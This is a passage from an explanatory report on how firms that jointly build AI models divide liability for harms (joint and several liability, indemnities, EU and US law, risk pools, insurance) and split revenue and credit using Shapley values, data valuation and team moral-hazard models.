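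The same thing could happen to C. If it had $2.5 billion, it could pay the $2 billion it would owe under several liability but not the $2.71 billion it would owe under joint and several liability. C would then go bankrupt, and A's bill would rise to $7 billion. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better for deterrence. Joint and several liability looks right for a group that includes a company as rich as NVIDIA or Google, but several liability might make a consortium of only start-ups more careful.

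The $10 billion example also assumes that the victims win against everyone. In practice they may win only against B, or settle early for less. Kornhauser and Revesz therefore reject the common view that solvent firms bear all of an insolvent partner's share, and find that the victims usually bear some of it. In one example, a victim with a $100 claim has an even chance of winning against each of two equally guilty firms. The claim is worth $50 under several liability, but $75 under joint and several liability if the two outcomes are independent, because one win is enough to recover the full $100. The extra $25 also makes the victim less willing to settle. Claims against A, B and C would rest on much of the same evidence, so their outcomes would probably be correlated. In that case, joint and several liability tends to encourage settlement as long as litigation is cheap.

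### Choosing partners and persuading rich firms to join

Under joint and several liability, A in effect insures B. If the chance of the $10 billion attack is 1 per cent over the life of the contract, B's inability to pay its full share adds about $18 million to A's expected costs and $7 million to C's. A therefore has good reason to inspect B's finances before signing. It could ask B to buy more insurance, provide a guarantee from a wealthy investor or accept a smaller share of the revenue. A could also choose a richer partner, even if B is better at safety training.

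Under several liability, A has no such worry and may even gain from having a poor partner. Suppose A and C give B all of the safety work, so a court puts 60 per cent of the fault on B and 20 per cent on each of the others. The victims would then recover only $4.5 billion. Several liability makes it easier for small firms to join, but it also gives rich firms a reason to assign the most dangerous tasks to the firm least able to pay damages.

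Rich firms will prefer several liability or a separate company. A shareholder normally risks only what it has invested, so if A, B and C founded a company with $1 billion in assets and that company alone were liable, the victims could be unable to collect $9 billion of their claim. The founders could still be liable for their own conduct, for example if A supplied a base model it knew was dangerous. A company like Noetra can therefore attract cautious investors, but the compensation available to victims depends largely on how much money stays in the company.

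Firms that share only rules are less likely to be held liable, but they still could be. In 1996 the Supreme Court of New Jersey held in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* that an industry association owed a duty of care to a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion. The association wrote the standards that blood banks followed, and it had resisted a screening test. An AI industry body that sets a weak common standard might face a similar claim. The law firm Holland & Knight lists the allocation of liability among the legal risks for AI companies that agree to slow development together.

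### Indemnity clauses

Indemnity shifts the whole loss from one firm to another, whereas contribution only shares it. Courts sometimes order indemnity, but firms usually agree on it by contract. The legal scholar J. Shahar Dillbary, citing Landes and Posner, describes how indemnity can improve care. The court holds every firm liable, then lets the others pass the whole loss to the firm that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In the earlier launch decision, that firm was C, which could have prevented the loss with its session cap.

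A contract can specify in advance that each firm pays for failures in its own part. A would indemnify the others for defects in the base model, B for refusals that fail a test they all agreed on, and C for misuse that it saw and did not stop. Each firm then has a reason to look after its own part. Attacks that pass through all three parts are harder to assign, so the contract needs a default split of liability for them. Otherwise, the firms will spend years arguing about which part failed.

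An indemnity only helps if the firm that gave it can afford to pay. If B promises to cover A's entire loss, A still gets nothing, because B's $0.5 billion has already gone to the victims. To protect A, B would have to back its promise with insurance or money in escrow. Most commercial contracts also cap indemnities, often at a multiple of the fees paid, which might cover a copyright dispute but not a $10 billion attack. A cap shouldn't protect a firm that hid a known flaw, since the firm would otherwise keep most of what it gained by hiding it.

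Victims aren't parties to the firms' agreements, so they can still pursue firm A even if firm C has agreed to indemnify it. A has to pay them and then seek reimbursement from C.

### European law

The EU regulates AI models and compensates victims under different laws, and these treat a consortium quite differently.

The AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to impose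 fines since 2 August 2026.

Several firms can easily fit parts of this definition at once. The Commission addressed this problem in its July 2025 guidelines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* reports that when a consortium has a model developed, the provider is typically the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. This gives the regulator someone to contact, but the coordinator must still report incidents that only C can see and explain refusals that only B understands. The three firms should therefore name the coordinator in their contract and oblige the others to send it the information it needs. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

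A firm that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If A trained the base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, B would become a provider only if its post-training took more than 2 × 10^25. If B doesn't know A's figure and can't estimate it, Freshfields reports, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. B could therefore take on a provider's duties after using much less computing power because A kept its figure secret, so B has a good reason to ask for it before signing.

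Most modifiers will stay below these thresholds. One that exceeds them normally has to document only its own changes, but if the model is in the systemic-risk class, the modifier takes on all of the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). C, which builds the model into a service, would usually be the provider of an AI system, and the model's provider owes it information on the model's capabilities and limits. Open release removes some paperwork but none of the systemic-risk duties. The Nemotron Coalition's base model could therefore need a provider responsible for all of those duties if it reaches the systemic-risk class. NVIDIA looks like the coordinator, but its announcement does not identify the provider.

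The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets the rules for compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software, including cloud software, now counts as a product, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can presume the defect or the link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

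This directive fits joint development better than the AI Act does, because it can hold several firms responsible. The text adopted by the Council of the EU covers the maker of the product, the makers of its defective components, and anyone who substantially modifies it outside the maker's control. If several of them are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. The one that pays can seek recourse from the others under national law, but no contract between the firms can reduce what they owe the victim.

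The three firms would be unlikely to avoid liability by blaming one another. C would probably count as the manufacturer if it sells the model under its own name, with A and B as component makers. A could defend itself by showing that the defect came from C's design or instructions. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw given the state of scientific knowledge, though A's own ignorance is no excuse. An attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the firms' liability if the court accepts the weak refusals as a defect. Because the firms can still update a hosted model, they remain liable for some defects that arise after release, including those caused by missing security updates.

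Under one exception that could suit B, a manufacturer that builds a micro or small enterprise's software into its product may agree by contract not to seek recourse against that enterprise. The victim can still sue B, but a larger partner that has made this agreement can't recover from B what it pays the victim. This encourages rich firms to work with small ones, but it weakens B's reason to be careful.

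The directive would still leave much of the $10 billion uncovered. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. An injured patient could sue under it, but the hospital would need a claim under contract or national fault law to recover the cost of its ruined network. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). By October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

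Liability is least certain for open-source models. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the original developers, is liable for defects in the software. But supplying software free of charge can still be a commercial activity. NVIDIA plans to give away a model that helps it sell chips, and a court is unlikely to treat this like a hobbyist's project. The smaller contributors to the coalition have a better argument for the exemption, particularly if they supply only data or tests.

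National governments had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June that only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts, some with notable differences. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for some time, but a substantial modification can bring an older model under the new rules.

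### State law in the United States

American state laws on frontier models deal mainly with disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. "Large" developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

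Neither law deals properly with a consortium. SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A new company founded by four rich firms, with no sales yet and no single firm in control, could train a frontier model without counting as a large developer, even though its owners have hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. This gap is probably a drafting accident, but it would appeal to anyone who wants to avoid the penalties.

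Firm A trained the base model, so it is clearly a developer. It is unclear whether A's computing counts toward B's total when B fine-tunes the model. C only hosts the model, so it may have no duty to report, although it is the firm most likely to notice an incident. A consortium covered by Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, also needs to settle which member acts as the developer. The safest course is for the development contract to name one firm to file the reports and to require C to alert that firm within hours of noticing an incident.

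These laws leave compensation to ordinary state law, which varies considerably. In California, defendants who share fault for an injury are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but only severally liable for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. In New York, a defendant with 50 per cent of the fault or less generally owes only its own share of the non-economic loss. In Illinois, a defendant with less than 25 per cent of the fault is only severally liable for most damages other than medical expenses. If the Illinois rule covered the whole $10 billion, C would pay $2 billion and A would pay $7.5 billion, about $0.7 billion more than A would pay under a split by fault. Whether a court put C's fault at 24 or 26 per cent could therefore affect what C pays more than any term in its contract.

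### Pooling the risk as nuclear operators do

All of these rules fail when the liable firms run out of money. The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms, preferably without public money. The United States has had a compensation scheme for nuclear accidents since 1957 under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress extended in 2024 to the end of 2065.

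The scheme has two layers. First, the operator of each large nuclear site buys $500 million of private insurance. Second, if an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country helps pay the excess, whether or not its own reactors were involved. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million, and a 5 per cent surcharge can raise the total to about $166 million. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe about $3.3 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. With roughly 95 reactors in the country, the two layers provide about $16 billion.

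The cover also protects suppliers and contractors, so victims don't have to work out which company was to blame. After a serious enough accident, the operators must also give up most of their legal defences. In return, their liability is capped at the size of the pool, and Congress has promised only to consider further help if damages exceed that. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, all from the first layer. The operators have never had to pay into the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly it would work.

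Such a pool would be much better for the victims of the hospital attack than several liability, because their compensation would no longer depend on B's ability to pay, but it would be much harder on the firms. If eight AI developers split the $9.5 billion above a first layer of $0.5 billion equally, each would owe about $1.19 billion. Nuclear operators would owe $100 million per reactor for the same loss. The AI firms would also need to agree on what to count in place of reactors when dividing the bill. Revenue is easy to measure but has little to do with danger. Computing power is more closely related to danger, but firms could hide it more easily.

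A single accident is also unlikely to damage reactors across the country, whereas one technique for getting around refusals might work on several companies' models in the same week. The pool would then face many claims at once, from members that were all short of money. A limit on liability is also open to the political objection that it subsidizes the industry if the worst accidents cost more than $16 billion. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive forbids national law from capping what a manufacturer owes under it.

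Pooling liability gives members a strong interest in one another's safety, which helped make peer inspection acceptable to nuclear operators. But it also lets a careless member pay only a fraction of the damage it causes. A pool for AI should charge the firm at fault more than the rest, for instance by making it pay a large deductible before the others contribute.

### Insurance as a form of regulation

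An insurer could help reduce harm by setting conditions and prices before an accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm overall, even though it gives the insured firm less reason to be careful. Insurers can charge riskier firms more, make them bear part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. Insurance helps if these measures prevent more harm than the firm's reduced caution causes.

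Trout's first condition is that firms must already tend to take too little care, since otherwise an insurer has nothing to correct. He finds several causes of this in frontier AI. A firm that would go bankrupt in a disaster ignores the damage it could never pay for, which is B's position. Companies are racing for market share, and much of the benefit of one firm's safety research goes to its rivals. Young companies with confident founders also tend to underestimate rare disasters. Trout thinks insurance can do the most about catastrophes that harm non-customers, because customers can at least take their business elsewhere.

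The insurer must also be able and willing to control the risk. Competing insurers may lower their prices and standards to win clients, so Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He doesn't expect one to form unless the government requires cover for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude and bans pure captives, which insure only the company that sets them up. He also finds that insurance works best when the law places liability on one party or doesn't require fault. A consortium could meet the first condition by making one member liable to victims and letting it buy cover for all members.

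A mutual insurer would itself be a kind of joint governance. If A, B and C all belonged to it, the insurer could require C to cap session length before it would cover the launch. A would no longer have to win a vote to get the cap, and B would pay a higher premium because of its weak finances.

Trout considers the objections that nobody can price the risk, that insurers would become a powerful lobby, and that mandatory insurance would crowd out direct regulation. The first looks the most serious. An insurer can learn from thousands of car crashes a day, but there has never been a $10 billion AI accident, and the models change every few months. Even a rough price would be better than the price of zero B now faces for damage beyond its means. But an insurer that guesses far too low could approve a dangerous launch and then go bankrupt along with its members. Insurers can lobby for stricter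 or weaker rules, and they have sometimes pressed for stricter ones to reduce their own losses. Mandatory insurance could crowd out regulation if politicians treat an insurance certificate as proof of safety.

Critics of regulation by insurance can cite insurers who underpriced risks to win business, or who encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. A monopoly mutual would have no competitor to undercut, but it would be owned by the companies it is supposed to discipline. They could agree to go easy on one another, or use the mutual's conditions to keep out newcomers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject, although he states that it did not fund the research. His case rests on economic theory and evidence from other industries, and no frontier developer has yet had to delay a launch to meet a mutual's safety conditions.

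## Dividing credit and revenue

If the three firms' model sells well and causes no trouble, they have to divide the credit for it. Credit can mean money, rights or public recognition, and a firm can easily get one without the others. Money is a share of the revenue or profit. Rights determine who owns the weights, who may use them and who may build the next model on them. Recognition means being named on the model, in its technical report or in the notice announcing a repaired flaw.

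Any revenue that goes to A leaves less for B and C. But all three could hold a full licence to the same weights, because copying them costs almost nothing. Each licence would be worth less if all three then sold the same service. Recognition can also be shared, although a name among forty attracts less attention than a name among three. The firms also want different things. B, the start-up, might accept less money if having its name on the model helped it raise capital, while C might care most about an exclusive right to host. A contract that settles only the revenue shares leaves out such trades and does not settle who may use the weights when it ends.

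### A price for each contribution

Suppose the firms agree on how much each firm and each combination of firms could earn in a year. A alone could earn $2 billion from its base model, B nothing, and C $1 billion by hosting other models. A and B together could earn $6 billion, A and C $5 billion, and B and C $1 billion. All three could earn $12 billion.

One could pay each firm what it adds when it joins, but that amount depends on the order in which the firms join. If the order is A, B, C, then A adds $2 billion, B adds $4 billion and C adds $6 billion. If C joins first and A last, C adds only $1 billion and A adds $11 billion. In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each participant's contribution over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value.

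| Order of joining (amounts in $ billion) | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A therefore gets $6 billion a year, and B and C get $3 billion each. The contract from the earlier launch example gave A half of the revenue ($6 billion), B a fifth ($2.4 billion) and C the rest ($3.6 billion). By Shapley's measure, that contract overpays C by $0.6 billion at B's expense.

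Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It pays out the whole amount. Firms that contribute equally to every group get equal pay, and a firm that adds nothing to any group gets nothing. If the same firms share two ventures, each firm's pay for both together equals the sum of its pay for each. The last condition is the hardest to defend as fair, but without it many other rules would qualify.

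A fair division is of little use if some firms would rather leave. The core is the set of divisions under which no subgroup would earn more by leaving together. Under the Shapley value, A gets $6 billion, compared with $2 billion alone, and B and C each get more than they could alone. Each pair also gets more than it would by leaving. A and B together get $9 billion instead of $6 billion, A and C get $9 billion instead of $5 billion, and B and C get $6 billion instead of $1 billion. The Shapley value is therefore in the core.

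Many other divisions are also in the core, including an equal split of $4 billion each and the original contract. Even if A took $11 billion and left B nothing and C $1 billion, no subgroup could do better on its own. The core therefore rules out very little in this example.

The Shapley value can also fall outside the core. If A and B could earn $11 billion without C, the formula would give them about $10.67 billion between them, so they would do better to leave. The Shapley value always lies in the core if each firm adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. The original figures meet that condition, but a group of firms whose skills overlap may not.

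### Groups that never formed

The calculation uses seven numbers, and the firms can observe only one of them, the $12 billion they earn together. They may have a rough idea of what each could earn alone. They can only guess what A and B would earn without C, because no such company exists, and they have an interest in the answer.

Suppose A and B claim they could earn $9 billion together instead of $6 billion. If C accepts this, the division becomes $6.5 billion for A, $3.5 billion for B and $2 billion for C. C loses $1 billion a year because of a forecast that nobody can check. Every extra billion that A and B claim for their partnership costs C a third of a billion. C can also make exaggerated claims of its own.

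The number of guesses grows quickly with the number of firms. NVIDIA and the eight founding members of the Nemotron Coalition could form 511 different groups. The 44 investors in Noetra, the Japanese company, could form about 17.6 trillion. Nobody would estimate all of these, so when many firms are involved, the calculation has to treat several firms as one or sample some of the orders in which firms could join. A group's earnings also depend on what the firms outside it do. If B and C joined a rival of A, A alone would probably earn less than $2 billion.

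The firms' choice of measure also affects safety. If they count only sales, B's work on refusals may lower its pay, because refusals turn away some paying customers. The firms should also subtract expected damages from each group's earnings, which requires another estimate. The Shapley value is probably most useful as a check on a negotiated deal. If B's Shapley share is 25 per cent under every plausible set of figures and the contract gives it 5 per cent, B has a good argument for more.

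### Measuring the value of data

For data, a developer can run some of these experiments by leaving out a dataset and measuring how much worse the model gets. In *Data Shapley* (2019), Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou treated each training example as a player and valued a group of examples by the test performance of a model trained on it. An exact calculation would require training a model on every possible subset, so they added examples in random orders and stopped when performance barely changed. Examples with low values often turned out to be mislabelled or of poor quality. The same method can value whole datasets from different firms.

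*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020), by Rachael Sim and colleagues, proposes rewarding parties that contribute data with models instead of money. Parties with more valuable data get better models. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the reward depends on the contribution. If firms A, B and C had Shapley values of 6, 3 and 3, a setting of 1 would give A the full model and B and C models worth half as much. At 0.5, B and C would get models worth about 71 per cent as much as the full model, and at 0 all three firms would get the full model.

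This approach takes advantage of how easy models are to copy, but the firms have to make some copies worse on purpose. That wastes value and could be dangerous if the weaker copies also have weaker refusals. The approach also can't work for a model the firms publish, since anyone can then download the best version.

Both papers dealt with models far smaller than today's. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), by Jiachen Wang and colleagues, avoids retraining. At each step of a single run, it estimates how much each example improved the model's performance on a separate validation set, and adds up these estimates. The method adds little computation to training, and the researchers used it while pre-training a small language model. It measures the data's value to the model the developer actually trained, which suits a contract better than an average over hypothetical models. But the values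 depend on the validation set. If C picks one full of coding problems, a firm's medical texts will appear to have almost no value.

*FlexOlmo* (2025), by Shi, Bhagia, Farhat and colleagues, changes the model instead. Each data owner trains a separate module on its own data, alongside a fixed copy of a common public model, and the developer then combines the modules. Users can also run the model without a given module. On 31 tasks, adding the owners' modules improved results by an average of 41 per cent relative to the public model. The design was meant to let owners control their data, but it would also make it much easier to value groups of owners that never formed. With three modules, a developer could test every combination without retraining the model.

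*Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, uses data valuations to set prices in a simulated market. Developers buy the data that improves their models most for the money, and sellers choose their prices with this in mind. Both sides benefited in the simulations, but real sellers would have to trust the buyer's measurements of what their data is worth.

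Data valuation can help the firms divide the part of the revenue they have set aside for data. They must still negotiate how large that part should be, because data valuation doesn't measure the value of A's chips, B's engineers or C's customers.

### Shared revenue and safety effort

Even a fair division can leave the firms too careless, because a team member tends to make too little effort when it bears the full cost of that effort but receives only part of the result. This tendency is called moral hazard in teams. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed it in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), for teams whose members can see the joint result but not one another's effort.

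Suppose three firms each choose a level of safety effort, e, which costs that firm e²/2, so each further bit of effort costs more than the last. Each unit of effort adds 1 to the total benefit, which the firms split equally. The group does best if each firm raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the total benefit, which happens at e = 1. The total benefit would then be 3, the total cost 1.5 and the joint surplus 1.5.

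But each firm receives only a third of what its effort adds, so it stops at e = 1/3. The total benefit falls to 1, the costs to about 0.17, and the joint surplus to about 0.83. A promise to make the full effort wouldn't hold, because each firm earns 0.5 if all three keep it, while a firm that quietly drops to e = 1/3 as the others carry on earns about 0.72.

Changing the shares doesn't solve this. With the Shapley shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter, the surplus is about 0.81, slightly less than with equal shares. Each firm would make the full effort only if it received the whole value of what it adds, so the group would have to pay out three dollars for every extra dollar it earned. The problem gets worse with more members. With equal shares, three firms achieve 56 per cent of the best possible surplus, while nine achieve 21 per cent.

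### Fining the whole team

Holmström's solution is to let money leave the team when the result is bad. Suppose an outsider fines every firm 0.25 whenever the total benefit falls below 3. The outsider doesn't need to know which firm cut its effort. A firm that cuts its effort to a third now earns 0.72 minus the fine, or 0.47, which is less than the 0.5 it would earn by making the full effort.

The outsider has to keep the fines. If it returned them to the firms in equal parts, each firm would get back what it paid. If they went to A, A would have a reason to hope for a bad year. Holmström thought this helps explain why ordinary companies have outside owners, who can take what a team forfeits.

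The fine makes full effort possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other two to make only a third of the full effort, it can't reasonably reach the target alone. All three then stay careless and pay the fine every year.

An outsider that profits when the firms miss their target may want them to miss it. In this example, it collects 0.75 in a bad year. It could secretly pay C 0.3, which is more than C's fine, to fall just short of the target, and it would still keep 0.45. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal raised this objection in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984). A charity or a public agency would be a safer choice than a company that depends on the money, but the firms would still have to trust it.

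Limited wealth is a bigger problem for safety than for ordinary work, because the bad result is a rare accident. Suppose stronger refusals would cost B $3 million and lower the chance of a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The work would be worthwhile for B only if the fine for a disaster were at least $3 billion, six times what B can pay. The firms could withhold some of B's revenue in advance, but reaching that sum would take many years.

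A bad result can also have hidden causes. If an attacker found a technique that no reasonable test would have caught, three careful firms would pay the fine. A cautious firm will want extra pay for that risk or refuse to sign. Careless firms can also avoid accidents for years by luck. After an accident, the firms may also have to pay damages to the victims, so the contract has to set the fine and the liability together, or the total could be far too high.

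If the firms can verify what each one spends on safety, a simpler solution is to share those costs in the same proportions as the benefits. B would then receive a third of the benefit of its work and bear a third of the cost, so it would choose the full effort. This works however the benefits are divided. But firms will describe ordinary engineering as safety work, so somebody has to check the bills. Cost sharing also doesn't strengthen the incentive for effort that never appears on a bill, such as taking a junior engineer's warning seriously.

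Japan's government plays a role somewhat like Holmström's outsider. Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* that the 387.3 billion yen for Noetra's project is only the first part of up to 1 trillion yen over five years, and that the rest depends on development progress. If the project falls behind, the state can keep the remaining 612.7 billion yen, and all of Noetra's investors lose. The government wants the model to succeed, so it has little reason to sabotage the work, but for the same reason it might keep paying after a poor year. The condition, as Chen describes it, is also about progress, and a team that hurries to meet a development target may take less care over safety.

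### Shares in the Japanese company

Noetra's investors divide the money through equity. Each shareholder receives its percentage of any dividends and of the proceeds if someone buys the company. Those percentages are uncertain. Asia Today's *日 ‘AI 국가연합’ 출범…소프트뱅크·NEC·혼다·소니, 1조 파라미터 美中추격*, which cites the Yomiuri newspaper, put the four founders' stakes at 10 per cent each, or only 40 per cent in total, whereas Jiji Press reported more than 10 per cent each. Both reports describe the other investors as minority shareholders, and both date from April, when some of those investors were still negotiating.

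Equity is much simpler than the Shapley value, because nobody has to estimate what Honda and NEC would have earned without Sony. But a firm's share depends on the money it invested, and the work it does afterwards increases its return only by raising the value of the whole company. If each founder has 10 per cent and Noetra pays out 10 billion yen, each gets 1 billion yen, whether it lent the company two engineers or fifty. Unless separate contracts pay for the engineers, moral hazard in teams arises again.

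The founders seem to expect their returns mostly from their own businesses rather than from dividends. NEC, for example, plans its own specialised models to power advanced services. NEDO, not Noetra, is to hold the intellectual property, and Asia Today reports that any Japanese company will be able to adapt the model for its own purposes, so a firm doesn't need shares to use it. A firm that lends engineers to Noetra can also benefit if they learn how to train a large model.

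Noetra uses a different rule for recognition, listing its 42 major participating companies in alphabetical order, so SoftBank comes after the instrument maker Shimadzu. This avoids an argument over rank, although the announcement also gives the four founders prominent places and quotes their chief executives. The list doesn't show what each company did.

### Credit for an open model

The Nemotron Coalition shares credit more generously than money. When NVIDIA launched the coalition in March, it described what each member was expected to contribute and quoted the members' chief executives or founders. In December, NVIDIA said more generally that it had built Nemotron 4 Super, which carries the NVIDIA brand, with "data, expertise and domain intelligence" from the coalition. Tom's Hardware reports that the December announcement also named two new cybersecurity partners, six more software and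 data partners, and a long list of firms that helped build the model. Such lists show who belongs to the group, but not whether a firm supplied a large dataset or a few test questions.

In March, NVIDIA did not specify a licence for the open model or say how revenue would be divided. It released earlier Nemotron models under its own Open Model License, which allows commercial use and modification and requires anyone who redistributes the model to include a notice crediting NVIDIA. If Nemotron 4 has the same terms, redistributors could drop the other contributors' names but would have to keep NVIDIA's. The members could easily prevent this by agreeing on a required notice that names all of them and describes what each one did.

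There may be no licence revenue to divide, because a model that anyone can download for free earns none. NVIDIA gains if the model's users buy its chips. The members can sell services based on the model, but so can their competitors, including firms that contributed nothing. Contributors mainly gain influence over the result. If the developers test the model on Cursor's data, for example, it should become better at the coding tasks that Cursor's customers care about. Sarvam wants models that put voice first and work across languages, which suits its own market. This influence explains why firms would contribute without a share of the revenue, but it doesn't reward them for safety work that protects people who aren't their customers.

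NVIDIA plans two more models, Ultra and Lightning, after Nemotron 4 Super. A member's data may improve these too, so the contract should specify whether the member continues to receive credit and whether it can refuse to let its data be reused.

### Secrecy and credit in Project Glasswing

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners search their own software for flaws, so a partner that takes credit for finding a serious flaw also admits that its software had one. That may be one reason partners asked for confidentiality agreements when they joined. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, traces the original secrecy to the partners.

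Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives the partners' results mostly as totals, partly for a good security reason. By convention, a researcher waits 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a fix is available, so that users have time to install it. The update does name a few companies. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. The update does not name a partner bank that used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

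Anthropic also credited the networking company Cisco for publishing a specification that helps others build a system for evaluating their software. Partners can take credit for a tool more easily than for finding a flaw, because publishing a tool doesn't reveal a weakness. This probably encourages them to share methods sooner than findings, which isn't a bad outcome while the flaws are still being fixed.

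Confidentiality becomes dangerous when a flaw affects other companies that use the same software. Anthropic later loosened the terms, and Tech Brew reports that partners may now share findings and best practices with security teams at other companies, regulators and the public. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the terms changed because the programme had matured. Rivals were also offering similar models to large organisations around that time, so outside pressure may have helped. The following week, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. The new terms permit such warnings and let partners claim credit in public, but they don't require partners to tell anyone, and the 90-day convention can still delay publication of the details.

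The programme's work on open-source software shows how poorly public credit can reflect who did the work. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, which by its model's estimate contained 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity. People had assessed 1,752 of these, and six independent security firms, which the update doesn't name, did most of that checking. Anthropic had reported about 530 severe flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had repaired 75. The number was low partly because the 90-day period had barely begun, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

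Shapley's reasoning would favour the maintainers here. If they already have hundreds of reports waiting, another report adds very little safety until somebody repairs the flaw, while another week of a maintainer's time adds a good deal. The model's discoveries still made the headlines, since large totals are easier to announce than a single repair in a little-known library.

### Accidents that did not happen

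Some repairs get no public credit. Of the 75 flaws maintainers had repaired, Anthropic counted 65 with a public advisory, and it suspected it had missed other repairs made without public notice. Even when a flaw has an advisory, nobody knows whether an attacker would have found it. The bank's $1.5 million success is unusually clear because the fraud was already under way when the bank stopped it.

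Suppose C's session cap lowers the yearly chance of a serious attack from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. That is a large reduction, but a quiet year is almost no evidence that the cap works, because a year without an attack is 95 per cent likely without the cap and 99 per cent likely with it. An observer who starts at even odds would need about 73 quiet years in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the cap works. Meanwhile, customers' complaints about short sessions are visible every day.

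People tend to reward visible rescues more than prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved an estimated $15 in later damage. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) describes a similar pattern inside companies, where managers reward people for heroic repairs and neglect the maintenance that would have prevented the breakdowns. A board that sees revenue every quarter and an attack perhaps once in twenty years will probably make the same mistake, although this evidence comes from voters and factory managers rather than AI firms.

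The three firms could instead pay for safety work they can observe, such as a flaw that B finds before launch or a test that A runs and documents. They would have to pay only for confirmed results, because paying for every report would attract many trivial ones. In Anthropic's open-source scan, the model had rated all 1,752 assessed flaws as high or critical, but reviewers confirmed that rating for only 62 per cent. The firms could also pay the firm that repairs a flaw at least as much as the one that finds it, and publish both names once the flaw is fixed. A firm whose warning delays a launch would still be hard to reward, because if the delay prevents harm, the only visible result is lost sales.

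## Why firms join, stay or leave

A firm will join a group, and stay in it, only if membership is worth at least as much as its outside option, which is what it would earn if it left or never joined. Economists call this the participation condition. A firm that thinks its share of the credit is fair may therefore still leave if somebody else offers more. To value membership, a firm should start with its revenue from the group, subtract the damages it may have to pay on behalf of a partner that can't afford them, and add anything else it values about the work, such as influence over the model.

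### When a partner gets a better offer

In the three-firm example, the Shapley calculation gave A $6 billion a year and B and C $3 billion each. Suppose a rival developer now offers C $4 billion a year to host its model, and C can't host both. C will leave unless A and B give up at least $1 billion a year of their shares. They can afford to, because they would keep $8 billion between them if C stayed and earn only $6 billion if it left. They would be worse off keeping C if they had to pay it more than $6 billion, so if C stays, bargaining will set its share between $4 billion and $6 billion.

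A and B also have to agree on who pays the extra $1 billion. Each would prefer the other to pay it, and if they argue for too long, C will leave and A and B will together lose $2 billion a year.
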